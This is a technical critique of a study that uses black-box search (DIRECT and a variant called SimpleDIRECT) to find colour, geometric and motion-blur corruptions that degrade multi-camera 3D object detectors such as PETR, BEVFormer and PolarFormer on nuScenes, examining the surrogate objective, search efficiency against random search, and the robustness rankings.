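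These jumps remain even when the image changes smoothly, because a tiny change in the image can still change the label the detector assigns. Wang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that scaling and translation are continuous, argue the same for blur, and assume it for small colour changes.

### The test on five frames

To check the surrogate, Wang and colleagues took five frames from the validation split of nuScenes-mini and attacked five detectors: DETR3D, ORA3D, two versions of PETR, and PolarFormer with ResNet-101. They ran 50 iterations of their search at each strength and plotted the distance L and the number of matches side by side. The number of matches fell as the distance rose, which they call a "strong negative correlation".

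This supports the surrogate less than it seems to, because part of the correlation follows from how L is defined. Each lost match adds between 0 and τ to L, so the two curves would have to move in opposite directions unless the matched boxes moved a great deal. The plots show only the settings that the search selected at each strength. A better test would compare L with mAP over many settings, including those the search rejected, to see whether the same setting is the most harmful by both measures.

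Their appendix contains a more informative experiment, although its purpose was different. Wang and colleagues tried a second objective that subtracts the confidence of the matched boxes:

L′ = Σ (min(d_v, τ) − confidence of the matched box)

Maximising L′ should push boxes away and lower the detector's confidence in them. The team tested the attack on the two versions of PETR with up to 2,500 queries. The table gives the averages over the five frames. Fewer matches and a larger distance mean a stronger attack.

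| Detector | Corruption | Matches, L | Matches, L′ | Distance, L | Distance, L′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, ResNet-50 | Brightness only | 23.6 | 24.0 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | Colour | 23.2 | 23.0 | 47.1 | 46.7 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | Scaling and translation | 14.4 | 17.2 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | Motion blur | 21.4 | 21.4 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| PETR, VoVNet | Brightness only | 28.2 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 39.4 |
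| PETR, VoVNet | Colour | 26.0 | 27.0 | 43.7 | 41.5 |
| PETR, VoVNet | Scaling and translation | 7.2 | 7.6 | 59.0 | 57.9 |
| PETR, VoVNet | Motion blur | 7.0 | 7.8 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

On clean images, the ResNet-50 version has 38.4 matches per frame and the VoVNet version has 36.4. Wang and colleagues report that the extra term did not improve the attack in seven of the eight settings, and the table shows that it did worse in six and tied in one. In the remaining setting, it lowered matches per frame from 23.2 to 23.0, a difference of one object in one of the five frames.

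The comparison favours L, however, because both metrics measure what L targets. A drop in confidence would show up in average precision, which the experiment does not report. The result therefore justifies leaving confidence out if the aim is to break matches, but it is weak evidence of which objective lowers mAP more. The two terms of L′ also have different units and no weight to balance them. A distance can contribute up to τ metres and a confidence at most 1.

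The surrogate score L only loosely determines the number of matches. In the row for scaling and translation on the ResNet-50 version, both searches ended at a distance of L = 55.3, but one left 14.4 matches per frame and the other 17.2, a difference of almost three detected objects per frame.

### Which threshold the search used

Wang and colleagues do not state the value of τ, but their results imply that it is below 2 metres if the same threshold is used for the match count and the distance, and each predicted box is matched to only one object. The ResNet-50 PETR finds 38.4 objects per clean frame, so the frames must contain at least that many on average. Under optimised blur, the VoVNet version has 7.0 matches left, which leaves at least 31.4 objects unmatched. With a threshold of 2 metres, these objects alone would bring the distance to at least 62.8, which is more than the reported 58.3.

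A threshold of 1 metre fits better but not perfectly. The highest distance in the table, 59.0, would then require at least 59 objects per frame. Wang and colleagues' random search on the VoVNet version with scaling and translation left 10.8 matches, so at least 48.2 objects would be missed and the distance should be at least 48.2, but they report 47.5.

The formula for L offers a possible explanation. In L, two pedestrians standing close together can share the same nearest box, but the matching rule counts that box only once. A little sharing would close the gap at 1 metre. At 2 metres, more than two objects per frame would have to share a box in the blur result, and more still if the frames contain objects that PETR misses even on clean images. The threshold is therefore more likely to be 1 metre. The code that the team released as RobustBEV contains the actual threshold, which anyone comparing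 new distances with the published ones should use.

### Are these corruptions natural?

The argument for calling the corruptions natural is that each type can occur without an attacker. Wang and colleagues also show that people can still recognise the scene. In their example frame, the colour shift is the most noticeable change, though the geometric shift is also visible. But people can also easily recognise scenes in images that no camera on a moving car would record.

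The attack corrupts each camera's image with separate settings, although real faults often have a common cause. When a car turns, all six images smear sideways by amounts that depend on a single turning rate. When it drives straight ahead, the side images smear horizontally and the front image smears outwards from its centre. The attack can instead blur one view diagonally and its neighbour vertically. It can also shift the hue by 54 degrees in one camera and by 54 degrees in the opposite direction in the next, so that a car visible in both images has two quite different colours.

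Some faults affect cameras separately, such as a knock to one mount or low sun on one side of the car. It is much less likely that all six cameras would have different faults at the same time, in the worst possible combination. If the harmful settings for each camera covered a tenth of its range, six independent draws would all be harmful only once in a million frames. A useful control would give all six cameras the same values, which reduces the settings from 24, 18 and 12 to 4, 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues report no such run, so their results do not show how much of the harm depends on choosing values separately for each camera.

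The blur is unrealistic even within a single image. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) criticises corruptions that treat the whole image alike, and its leading example is motion blur of the same length at every distance. A car travelling at 54 kilometres per hour moves 15 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If its camera faces sideways and has a focal length of 1,140 pixels, an object 5 metres away smears over 34 pixels, one at 20 metres over 9, and one at 60 metres over 3. A uniform kernel of 9 pixels is right at 20 metres, too weak at 5 metres and too strong at 60 metres. Distant objects occupy few pixels, so the excess blur may matter most for them.

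Kar and colleagues make blur depend on distance. They use the image's depth to turn it into a cloud of 3D points, move a virtual camera along a short path, and render the view from several positions on that path. They fill the gaps behind objects and combine the views into one blurred image. The path can run across the scene or towards it, so the method covers both side and front cameras. If a dataset has no depth data, they estimate depth with a neural network.

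Their set has 20 corruptions, and several are relevant to the other parts of the attack. For lighting, they place new light sources in a 3D model of the scene, which produces shadows, whereas Wang and colleagues add the same brightness to every pixel. For low light, they darken the image and add the noise a real sensor produces, which the attack leaves out. They also change the camera's field of view and tilt by rendering the scene again, so the image shows what the changed camera would see. Shifting the original image instead leaves a strip along one edge for which it contains no data.

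Kar and colleagues report that the weaknesses their corruptions expose correlate well with those found using photorealistic computer graphics. They mainly tested models that estimate depth and surface orientation, not 3D detectors for cars, so their work shows how to make the blur more realistic but not how much it would still harm these detectors. They also argue that most real-world failures come from naturally occurring changes, not adversarial ones. By adversarial they mean imperceptible worst-case changes, such as pixel noise, but the argument also applies to a search that selects rare combinations of ordinary faults.

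A more realistic attack on a BEV detector could adopt their method and search over the car's speed and turning rate instead of twelve separate blur settings. All six images would then be consistent with one movement. If the detector failed, it would be in a situation that a driver could encounter.

The colour shift has a different weakness, because rotating the hue is an odd way to model a sensor. Cameras often differ in white balance, which tints the whole picture, including grey surfaces such as the road. Rotating the hue leaves grey unchanged and moves every other colour by the same angle, so red becomes orange and green becomes blue-green. This rotation probably contributes little to the damage. In the table above, brightness alone reduces the ResNet-50 PETR from 38.4 matches to 23.6, and adding hue and saturation lowers that only to 23.2. For the VoVNet version, brightness accounts for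 8.2 of the 10.4 lost matches.

### When a geometric shift is a calibration error

The geometric corruption raises the most serious question of interpretation, because its meaning depends on the calibration that the detector receives. In the original image, an object at sideways position X and depth Z appears at the horizontal pixel

x = f × X/Z + c

where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the image centre. Solving the corruption's equation for the new pixel gives

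x′ = (f / s_h) × X/Z + (c − t_h) / s_h

This is the formula for a camera with focal length f / s_h and image centre (c − t_h) / s_h. The altered image is therefore a correct image from a slightly different camera, apart from the missing strip at the edge. A detector that still uses the old focal length and centre is miscalibrated, but with the new values it could convert pixels to directions without error.

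The errors at full strength are large. A camera with a focal length of 1,140 pixels would behave like one with a focal length between 1,036 and 1,267 pixels. A horizontal shift of 160 pixels corresponds to turning the camera by about 8 degrees without updating the detector's calibration, and a vertical shift of 90 pixels to tilting it by about 4.5 degrees. A loose mount could turn or tilt one camera this far. Wang and colleagues motivate the test with cameras that differ from those in the training data, but such cameras would normally come with their own calibration.

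The paper does not mention updating the camera calibration. In its formulation, the corruption S_θ changes only the images and the detector F stays the same, so the calibration most likely stays the same too. If so, part of the damage from scaling and translation comes from using the wrong focal length and centre. If the RobustBEV code does update the calibration, the same scores would instead show that detectors fail on these images even when given the correct geometry.

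Running each geometric corruption twice, once with the old calibration and once with the corrected one, would separate the two effects. Any drop in performance that remained with the corrected calibration would come from the detector's difficulty with an unfamiliar image, and the difference between the runs would measure its dependence on accurate calibration. The correction is easy to apply because BEVDet already makes the equivalent adjustment when it crops or rescales images during training.

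## Finding the worst corruption without gradients

A tester with black-box access can't calculate which change to a setting will do more harm, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Just three values for each of the 24 geometric settings give 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, combinations. Wang and colleagues therefore use a variant of DIRECT ("dividing rectangles"), an algorithm that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman introduced in 1993 in *Lipschitzian optimization without the Lipschitz constant*.

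### How DIRECT divides up the settings

DIRECT rescales every setting to run from 0 to 1, so that all possible combinations form a cube with one dimension per setting. It then samples the cube and cuts it into smaller and smaller boxes, concentrating on the promising ones. The procedure is easiest to follow with one setting, such as a brightness change between −0.3 and 0.3:

1. DIRECT runs the detector at the centre of the range, a brightness change of 0.
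2. It moves a third of the range's width to either side and runs the detector at −0.2 and +0.2.
3. It cuts the range into thirds: −0.3 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 0.3. Each third now has one of the three tested values at its centre.
4. It chooses one or more pieces and repeats the procedure inside them.

The surrogate objective L adds up the distances between objects and their nearest boxes. Suppose L is 20 at the centre, 32 at −0.2 and 26 at +0.2. The three pieces are equally wide, so DIRECT chooses the one with the highest L, which is the darkest, and queries −0.267 and −0.133. If the harm keeps growing towards the dark end, the next queries in that direction are −0.289 and −0.296, and later ones get closer to −0.3 without reaching it.

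With several settings, DIRECT first queries the centre and then two points per setting, each of which differs from the centre only in that setting. The documentation for SciPy, a scientific software library, describes the same first round, with one centre and 2n further points for n settings. After the centre, this round takes 48 queries for the geometric corruption, 36 for colour and 24 for motion blur.

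DIRECT then cuts the cube into thirds along the setting whose queries gave the highest L, cuts the middle third along the next best setting, and so on. This order puts the most harmful points in the largest boxes. In later rounds, it cuts a box only along its longest edges.

Each query moves only one setting away from the centre of a box, so the corruption builds up gradually. After the first round, the worst geometric corruption still has 23 of its 24 settings at their clean values. Moving all 24 takes at least 24 successive divisions, which require 48 + 46 + … + 2 = 600 queries, and more if the algorithm divides other boxes along the way. A random draw, by contrast, changes all 24 at once.

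### Choosing which boxes to divide

A box deserves attention if L is high at its centre, because even worse settings may lie nearby, or if it is large, because much of it is unexplored. The right balance depends on how fast L can change as the settings move. If K is an upper limit on that rate (a Lipschitz constant), then the highest L that a box can contain is

highest possible L = L at the centre + K × half the longest edge

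Nobody knows K for a detector, so DIRECT considers all positive values. It divides every box that would have the highest possible L for at least one value of K, if that box could also beat the best L so far by at least a small margin. Among boxes of the same size, only the one with the highest L can qualify. Wang and colleagues measure size by the longest edge, as Gablonsky (2001) did in *Modifications of the DIRECT Algorithm*.

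For example, suppose that the best boxes of three sizes have edges of 1, 1/3 and 1/9, and that L at their centres is 20, 32 and 34. The smallest box comes first if K is below 18, the middle one if K is between 18 and 36, and the largest if K is above 36, so DIRECT divides all three. If L at the centre of the middle box were 30 instead, that box would rank above the smallest only for K above 36, and above the largest only for K below 30. It would never come first, so DIRECT would skip it.

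### GeoRobust and image classifiers

Several of the same researchers had already used DIRECT on a simpler problem. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presented GeoRobust, which searches for the rotation, scaling and shift most likely to make an image classifier give the wrong label. It minimises the gap between the classifier's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other. It searches over only four settings, one for rotation, one for scaling and two for the shift. A graphics card can classify many images at once, so GeoRobust divides more boxes per round than DIRECT.

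The classifier ResNet50 had an accuracy of 74% on a sample of photographs. GeoRobust reduced this to 46% using rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, with an average of 1,295 queries per image. Grid search also reached 46% but took 100,000 queries, and random search reached 49% with 8,000. With rotation alone, all three methods reached 58%, so GeoRobust's advantage appeared only when other transformations were added, and even then random search with enough queries came close.

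GeoRobust also estimates how bad the worst case could be by extrapolating from the steepest slope found so far. Wang, Xu and colleagues call an image verified if the classifier would still be right at that estimate. For the large version of BEiT, the most robust of their 18 classifiers, accuracy was 85.6% on clean images and 65.6% under attack, and 58.2% of the images were verified. Verification is a good estimate rather than a proof because the observed slope may be smaller than the true K.

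### What SimpleDIRECT changes

Detectors that combine six cameras are slower than classifiers, and Wang and colleagues could run them on only one modified frame at a time. Their variant, SimpleDIRECT, therefore divides fewer boxes per round. A box must still have the highest L of its size and be able to beat the best L so far, but it no longer has to come first for some value of K. The middle box with an L of 30 in the example above now qualifies. When K is 30, the largest value at which this box still matches the largest box, it could contain an L of 35, above the best so far, 34.

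If more than R boxes qualify, SimpleDIRECT ranks them by this score:

score = L + 0.5 × size × steepest observed slope

The search keeps the R − 1 boxes with the highest scores and adds the largest box. A box's score is the value L would have at the edge of the box if the steepest slope continued that far. In the brightness example, L rose by 12 over the third of the range between the centre and −0.2, so the slope is 36 per full range. The dark third then scores 32 + 0.5 × 1/3 × 36 = 38. The bright third has a slope of 18 and scores 29.

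Including the largest box ensures that the search eventually reaches every region. With R = 1, SimpleDIRECT divides only the largest box, and 2,000 queries are far too few to divide all the boxes that still span the full range of some setting. The search therefore tries only three values for each setting: the middle of its range and the points two thirds of the way from the middle to either end. With larger values of R, the search can also divide the most harmful boxes, down to 1/729 of a setting's range.

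Wang and colleagues justify dropping the condition with a test on the six-variable Schwefel function, a standard artificial problem. Over 50 rounds, the old condition let through far more boxes than the requirement to beat the best L did, so it contributed little to the selection. They also point out that their ranking takes less computation, but with at most seven box sizes to compare, the saving is negligible next to a single run of a detector.

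Wang and colleagues also repeated the GeoRobust setup on image classifiers. SimpleDIRECT was about a second faster per image than DIRECT on all five models, for instance taking 3.9 seconds instead of 5.0 on ResNet50. It fooled three of the models slightly more often, by 0.23 to 0.25 percentage points, which corresponds to one extra image per model in a sample of 500. It tied on the other two. The speed gains fit their description of the improvements as "substantial and generalisable", but the gains in attack strength do not.

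### What the convergence guarantee is worth

SimpleDIRECT comes with a guarantee. After T rounds with n settings, the gap between the highest L found and the highest L possible is less than

K × (T + 1)^(−1/n)

The exponent makes this bound shrink very slowly when there are many settings. Halving it takes about 2ⁿ times as many rounds.

| Search | Settings | Increase in rounds needed to halve the bound | Bound after 2,000 rounds |
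|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRobust, all transformations | 4 | 16 times | 0.15 K |
| Motion blur | 12 | 4,096 times | 0.53 K |
| Colour | 18 | 262,144 times | 0.66 K |
| Scaling and translation | 24 | 16.8 million times | 0.73 K |

The last column is optimistic, because each round takes many queries and a budget of 2,000 queries allows far fewer than 2,000 rounds. Even so, all three bounds for the detector attack are weaker than the bound a tester gets from one query at the centre of the cube. No point of the cube is more than half its width from the centre in any setting, so the highest possible L exceeds L at the centre by at most K/2. For the geometric corruption, the formula improves on K/2 only after 16.8 million rounds.

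Gablonsky's count of the rounds, which Wang, Xu and colleagues use in their proof, leads to the same conclusion. If the algorithm divides one box per round, it needs 3²³ rounds, or about 94 billion, before every box has been divided along all 24 settings. The guarantee also assumes that L is continuous, which isn't strictly true.

The guarantee therefore gives almost no information about how close the published attacks come to the true worst case. SimpleDIRECT may still search well, because changing one setting at a time suits a problem where the settings interact little. Most objects appear in one camera, or two if they are near the edge of a view, so the harm done through one camera should depend little on the settings of the others. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works better than simpler methods.

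### The comparison on PETR

Wang and colleagues compared the search methods on the same five frames that they used to check the surrogate. The targets were PETR with ResNet-50 and PETR with VoVNet, which find 38.4 and 36.4 objects per clean frame. Every search had a budget of up to 2,000 queries. Besides DIRECT and SimpleDIRECT, the comparison included:

- **Random search**, which tries random settings and keeps the worst result.
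- **Fixed extremes**, which set everything to the top of its range (Natural+) or the bottom (Natural−) without any search.
- **Bayesian optimisation**, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts L for untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction, and the method next tries the setting with the highest expected improvement.

The first table gives the matches left per frame. Fewer matches mean a stronger attack.

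| Method | Colour, ResNet-50 | Colour, VoVNet | Scaling and translation, ResNet-50 | Scaling and translation, VoVNet | Motion blur, ResNet-50 | Motion blur, VoVNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 24.4 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 23.6 | 9.8 |
| Natural+ | 28.8 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 36.0 | 30.4 |
| Natural− | 23.4 | 27.2 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 36.2 | 31.0 |
| DIRECT | 24.0 | 27.2 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 22.4 | 7.0 |
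| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 24.8 | 15.6 | 7.6 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 1 | 23.2 | 27.4 | 14.6 | 10.0 | 23.4 | 9.2 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 2 | 23.2 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 7.2 | 21.4 | 6.8 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 3 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 21.4 | 7.0 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 4 | 23.2 | 26.8 | 14.4 | 7.6 | 22.4 | 7.0 |

The second table gives L, for which higher values mean a stronger attack, and the average run time in minutes.

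| Method | Colour, ResNet-50 | Colour, VoVNet | Scaling and translation, ResNet-50 | Scaling and translation, VoVNet | Motion blur, ResNet-50 | Motion blur, VoVNet | Minutes, ResNet-50 | Minutes, VoVNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 37.1 | 42.6 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 39.4 | 51.0 | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Natural+ | 40.3 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 34.3 | 40.6 | – | – |
| Natural− | 43.4 | 40.4 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 34.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
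| DIRECT | 45.9 | 41.5 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 48.3 | 58.3 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 48.5 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 58.7 | 46.4 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 29.0 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 1 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 46.6 | 57.4 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 2 | 46.9 | 43.3 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 48.5 | 58.3 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 3 | 47.1 | 43.7 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 48.5 | 58.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| SimpleDIRECT, R = 4 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 55.3 | 58.8 | 48.3 | 58.3 | 8.6 | 7.6 |

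### How much the algorithm adds to random search

The difference between random search and SimpleDIRECT with R = 3, the version Wang and colleagues later used, is the gain from using the better algorithm.

| Detector | Corruption | Matches lost to random search | Further matches lost to SimpleDIRECT | Random search's share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, ResNet-50 | Colour | 14.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
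| PETR, ResNet-50 | Scaling and translation | 18.8 | 5.2 | 78% |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | Motion blur | 14.8 | 2.2 | 87% |
| PETR, VoVNet | Colour | 8.8 | 1.6 | 85% |
| PETR, VoVNet | Scaling and translation | 25.6 | 3.6 | 88% |
| PETR, VoVNet | Motion blur | 26.6 | 2.8 | 90% |

Random search thus accounts for 78% to 92% of the lost matches. The algorithm's contribution looks larger relative to the matches that remain after random search. Under scaling and translation, for example, it cuts the VoVNet version's matches by a third, from 10.8 to 7.2. But random search is enough to show whether PETR breaks under these corruptions.

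Wang and colleagues conclude that the optimisation methods beat "random and natural corruptions" and that this shows the limits of benchmarks with random settings. But their random search keeps the worst of up to 2,000 draws, so it is already much harsher than such a benchmark. Separating the harm of a typical corruption from the extra harm found by repeated draws would require the average over all the random draws. The searches must have produced these numbers, but the paper doesn't report them.

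### What the fixed extremes reveal

The fixed extremes give a partial answer, because they involve no search. For colour, they do surprisingly well. Natural−, which darkens the images, weakens their colours and rotates their hues, leaves the ResNet-50 version with 23.4 matches. That makes it a stronger attack than random search (24.4) or DIRECT (24.0), and weaker than SimpleDIRECT (23.2) by only one object in five frames. On the VoVNet version, Natural− ties with DIRECT at 27.2. The claim that optimisation beats fixed settings therefore doesn't hold for DIRECT under colour shifts.

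The attack may not need a different fault in each camera. Natural− appears to give all six cameras the same values, since it puts every setting at the bottom of the same range. If so, a colour fault shared by all the cameras harms the ResNet-50 version nearly as much as a combination that SimpleDIRECT tailored to each camera.

For scaling and translation, SimpleDIRECT's search finds worse corruptions than the single extreme setting used by Natural+. On the ResNet-50 version, SimpleDIRECT leaves 14.4 matches, compared with 19.2 for Natural+ and 19.6 for random search. On the VoVNet version, SimpleDIRECT leaves 7.2, random search 10.8 and Natural+ 13.4.

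Motion blur looks like the best case for searching. The fixed extremes leave the ResNet-50 version with about 36 of its 38.4 matches, while random search leaves 23.6. On the VoVNet version, the fixed extremes leave about 31 and random search leaves 9.8. However, "extreme" means little for this corruption, because the settings control only the angle and tilt of the blur, not its length. Angles of −π and π describe the same horizontal line, so Natural+ and Natural− are both horizontal smears with opposite tilts. This would explain why their results are almost the same.

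The blur results therefore suggest that PETR performs fairly well when the blur is horizontal in all cameras, but badly with some other angles or combinations of angles. This matters for realism because a turning car's camera images blur mostly sideways. A simple control would apply the same angle to all six cameras and vary it in steps of, say, 10 degrees. With equal weights, this would take 18 queries per frame and show whether a single bad angle explains the damage or whether the angles have to differ between cameras.

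### Whether SimpleDIRECT is the best search

SimpleDIRECT with R = 3 leaves fewer matches than plain DIRECT in four of the six comparisons, ties in one and leaves more in one. It leaves more under scaling and translation on the ResNet-50 version, with 14.4 matches against 13.8 for DIRECT. On average, SimpleDIRECT leaves about 0.8 fewer matches per frame.

Bayesian optimisation is the strongest method for colour. It leaves the ResNet-50 version with 19.8 matches, 3.4 fewer than SimpleDIRECT, and the VoVNet version with 24.8, 1.2 fewer. This is possibly because it can try settings at the edge of the range, where colour shifts seem to do the most harm, while DIRECT and SimpleDIRECT only approach the edge. The published SimpleDIRECT scores for colour are therefore not the worst case, since Bayesian optimisation found more harmful settings with the same nominal budget. It is weaker than SimpleDIRECT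 under the other two corruptions, though the gap for scaling and translation on the VoVNet version is only 0.4 matches.

Finer settings make little difference for colour or for scaling and translation on the ResNet-50 version. With R = 1, which allows only three values per setting, SimpleDIRECT reaches 23.2 matches for colour and 14.6 for scaling and translation, compared with 23.2 and 14.4 for larger values of R. Finer settings help more on the VoVNet version, where R = 3 reduces the matches under scaling and translation from 10.0 to 7.2.

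A stronger version of random search might close some of the remaining gap. Random search draws the settings of all six cameras together, so a draw does well only if its settings are harmful in every camera. Suppose the harm in each camera varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the total is the sum. The best of 2,000 joint draws then typically reaches about 5.2 out of 6. If the tester instead corrupted one camera at a time, with 333 queries for each, and combined the six worst results, the total would be almost 6. Real cameras overlap a little, so the harm wouldn't add up exactly, but this baseline is easy to run and would be a harder test for SimpleDIRECT.

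### How reliable the comparison is

All these differences come from five frames, and the comparison has no error bars. One object in one frame changes an average by 0.2, so the difference between SimpleDIRECT and random search ranges from 6 objects in total (colour, ResNet-50) to 26 (scaling and translation, ResNet-50). Random search and Bayesian optimisation also depend on chance, unlike DIRECT and SimpleDIRECT, and the paper doesn't report how many times each was run. A method no better than another would still beat it on all five frames by luck one time in 32.

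Wang and colleagues also tuned SimpleDIRECT on the detectors they used for the comparison. They chose R = 3 based on the results above and picked the depth limit after running DIRECT at five depths on both versions of PETR. Choosing R = 3 over R = 2 makes almost no difference, but the gap between SimpleDIRECT and DIRECT is small enough for this kind of tuning to matter.

The query budget is uncertain too. The comparison of search methods gives a limit of 2,000 queries. The comparison of objectives, in the appendix, repeats all twelve of SimpleDIRECT's numbers for R = 3 but gives a limit of 2,500. Either one of the limits is wrong, or none of the searches found anything better in the last 500 queries. If SimpleDIRECT had 2,500 queries, it had 25% more than random search. The advantage would probably be small, because 500 more queries would give random search only a one-in-five chance of finding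 a worse corruption than it found in the first 2,000.

The figures for random search contain a more puzzling inconsistency. If the matching threshold is 1 metre, as the results suggest, every missed object adds 1 to L. The number of matches plus L should then equal the number of real objects plus the summed distances of the matched ones, which can't vary much between methods. This total is between 65 and 73 for all the other methods, but between 58 and 63 for random search in five of the six cases.

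Most likely, the matches and L for random search come from different draws. If the matches are the fewest in any draw, random search had an advantage, because the other methods kept the setting with the highest L even when another setting left fewer matches. The matches would then understate the algorithm's contribution. The L values also support a larger contribution, since SimpleDIRECT reached 47.1 under colour on the ResNet-50 version and random search reached 37.1. A rerun that recorded both numbers for the same draw would settle this.

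### What a search costs

Running the detector takes most of the time. Random search took 8.2 minutes on the ResNet-50 version, or about a quarter of a second per query if it used its full budget on one frame. SimpleDIRECT with R = 3 took 9.6 minutes and DIRECT took 9.5, so the simpler selection rule saved no time here. Bayesian optimisation took 55.1 minutes because it refits its statistical model as results come in. SimpleDIRECT could have made about 11,000 queries in that time, so an equal time limit would favour it more than an equal number of queries does.

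Wang and colleagues ran all the experiments on a desktop computer with one RTX 3090 graphics card. SimpleDIRECT took 7.8 minutes per frame on the VoVNet version, so searching all 6,019 validation frames would take about 33 days for one corruption and one detector. They therefore restricted the frame-by-frame comparison of ten detectors to nuScenes-mini.

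## Ten detectors under optimised corruption

The official split of nuScenes-mini reserves two scenes for validation, or about 80 annotated frames. Wang and colleagues searched for a separate corruption for each combination of frame, detector and corruption type, using SimpleDIRECT with R = 3 and up to 2,500 queries. They used the same corruption strengths as in their main tests. The benchmark may have required up to six million detector runs.

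The table gives mAP first and NDS second. The numbers after PETR's VoVNet versions are approximate input image widths in pixels.

| Detector | Clean | Colour | Scaling and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | 0.189 / 0.279 | 0.108 / 0.223 | 0.085 / 0.206 | 0.100 / 0.179 |
| BEVFormer, small, earlier frames | 0.355 / 0.399 | 0.231 / 0.291 | 0.182 / 0.254 | 0.159 / 0.231 |
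| BEVFormer, base | 0.319 / 0.357 | 0.187 / 0.261 | 0.131 / 0.224 | 0.180 / 0.246 |
| BEVFormer, base, earlier frames | 0.294 / 0.426 | 0.187 / 0.223 | 0.131 / 0.237 | 0.160 / 0.229 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | 0.298 / 0.321 | 0.095 / 0.162 | 0.113 / 0.194 | 0.104 / 0.170 |
| PETR, VoVNet 800 | 0.341 / 0.363 | 0.155 / 0.234 | 0.069 / 0.177 | 0.010 / 0.081 |
| PETR, VoVNet 1600 | 0.380 / 0.402 | 0.184 / 0.263 | 0.105 / 0.197 | 0.093 / 0.189 |
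| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 0.367 / 0.408 | 0.282 / 0.323 | 0.149 / 0.261 | 0.229 / 0.326 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 0.429 / 0.471 | 0.329 / 0.409 | 0.119 / 0.273 | 0.272 / 0.367 |
| DETR3D | 0.313 / 0.375 | 0.227 / 0.306 | 0.129 / 0.242 | 0.169 / 0.268 |
| ORA3D | 0.359 / 0.410 | 0.276 / 0.350 | 0.127 / 0.249 | 0.199 / 0.283 |
| BEVDet | 0.300 / 0.356 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

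The table has twelve rows for ten detectors because both sizes of BEVFormer appear with and without earlier frames. The team attacked only the single-frame versions and reused the resulting images on the other two, so the scores for those two are not worst cases.

The benchmark has no random search with the same budget, so it can't show by itself how much of the damage comes from choosing the settings and how much from the corruptions.

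### Whether PolarFormer is the most robust

Wang and colleagues define the most robust detector as the one with the highest score on corrupted images, and they name PolarFormer. Its VoVNet version has the highest NDS under all three corruptions. It also has the highest mAP under colour and blur, but ranks only seventh of the twelve entries on mAP under scaling and shifting.

The difference comes from the quality of the boxes that still match. Under scaling and shifting, the VoVNet PolarFormer scores worse on finding objects than the small BEVFormer, which uses earlier frames: mAP contributes 0.06 to PolarFormer's NDS and 0.09 to BEVFormer's. But PolarFormer describes the objects it finds more accurately, so the five error terms contribute 0.21 to its NDS, compared with 0.16 for BEVFormer.

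Dividing each corrupted score by the clean score changes the ranking again. The next table gives the percentage of the clean score that each detector keeps.

| Detector | mAP, colour | mAP, scaling and shift | mAP, blur | NDS, colour | NDS, scaling and shift | NDS, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, small | 57 | 45 | 53 | 80 | 74 | 64 |
| BEVFormer, small, earlier frames | 65 | 51 | 45 | 73 | 64 | 58 |
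| BEVFormer, base | 59 | 41 | 56 | 73 | 63 | 69 |
| BEVFormer, base, earlier frames | 64 | 45 | 54 | 52 | 56 | 54 |
| PETR, ResNet-50 | 32 | 38 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 53 |
| PETR, VoVNet 800 | 45 | 20 | 3 | 64 | 49 | 22 |
| PETR, VoVNet 1600 | 48 | 28 | 24 | 65 | 49 | 47 |
| PolarFormer, ResNet-101 | 77 | 41 | 62 | 79 | 64 | 80 |
| PolarFormer, VoVNet | 77 | 28 | 63 | 87 | 58 | 78 |
| DETR3D | 73 | 41 | 54 | 82 | 65 | 71 |
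| ORA3D | 77 | 35 | 55 | 85 | 61 | 69 |
| BEVDet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under scaling and shifting, the VoVNet PolarFormer keeps 28% of its mAP, while the small BEVFormer that uses earlier frames keeps 51%. This comparison favours BEVFormer because the search targeted a different version of it. Among the detectors that the search attacked directly, the single-frame small BEVFormer keeps the largest share, 45%, but its mAP after the attack is 0.085, lower than PolarFormer's 0.119. It keeps a large share mainly because its mAP was already low before the attack.

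Wang and colleagues rank the detectors by absolute score, which reflects how well each one still detects objects under corruption. That is the right measure for choosing a detector for a car. But they also suggest that PolarFormer's polar coordinates help it understand geometry, which is a claim about design, and testing whether a design resists corruption requires accounting for the detector's clean score.

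They do offer one comparison between detectors with similar clean scores, namely ORA3D, the VoVNet 1600 version of PETR and the ResNet-101 PolarFormer, and describe PolarFormer as "notably more robust than the others". PolarFormer is clearly more robust than PETR, but its mAP lead over ORA3D is 0.006 under colour, 0.022 under scaling and shifting, and 0.030 under blur, and ORA3D has the higher NDS under colour.

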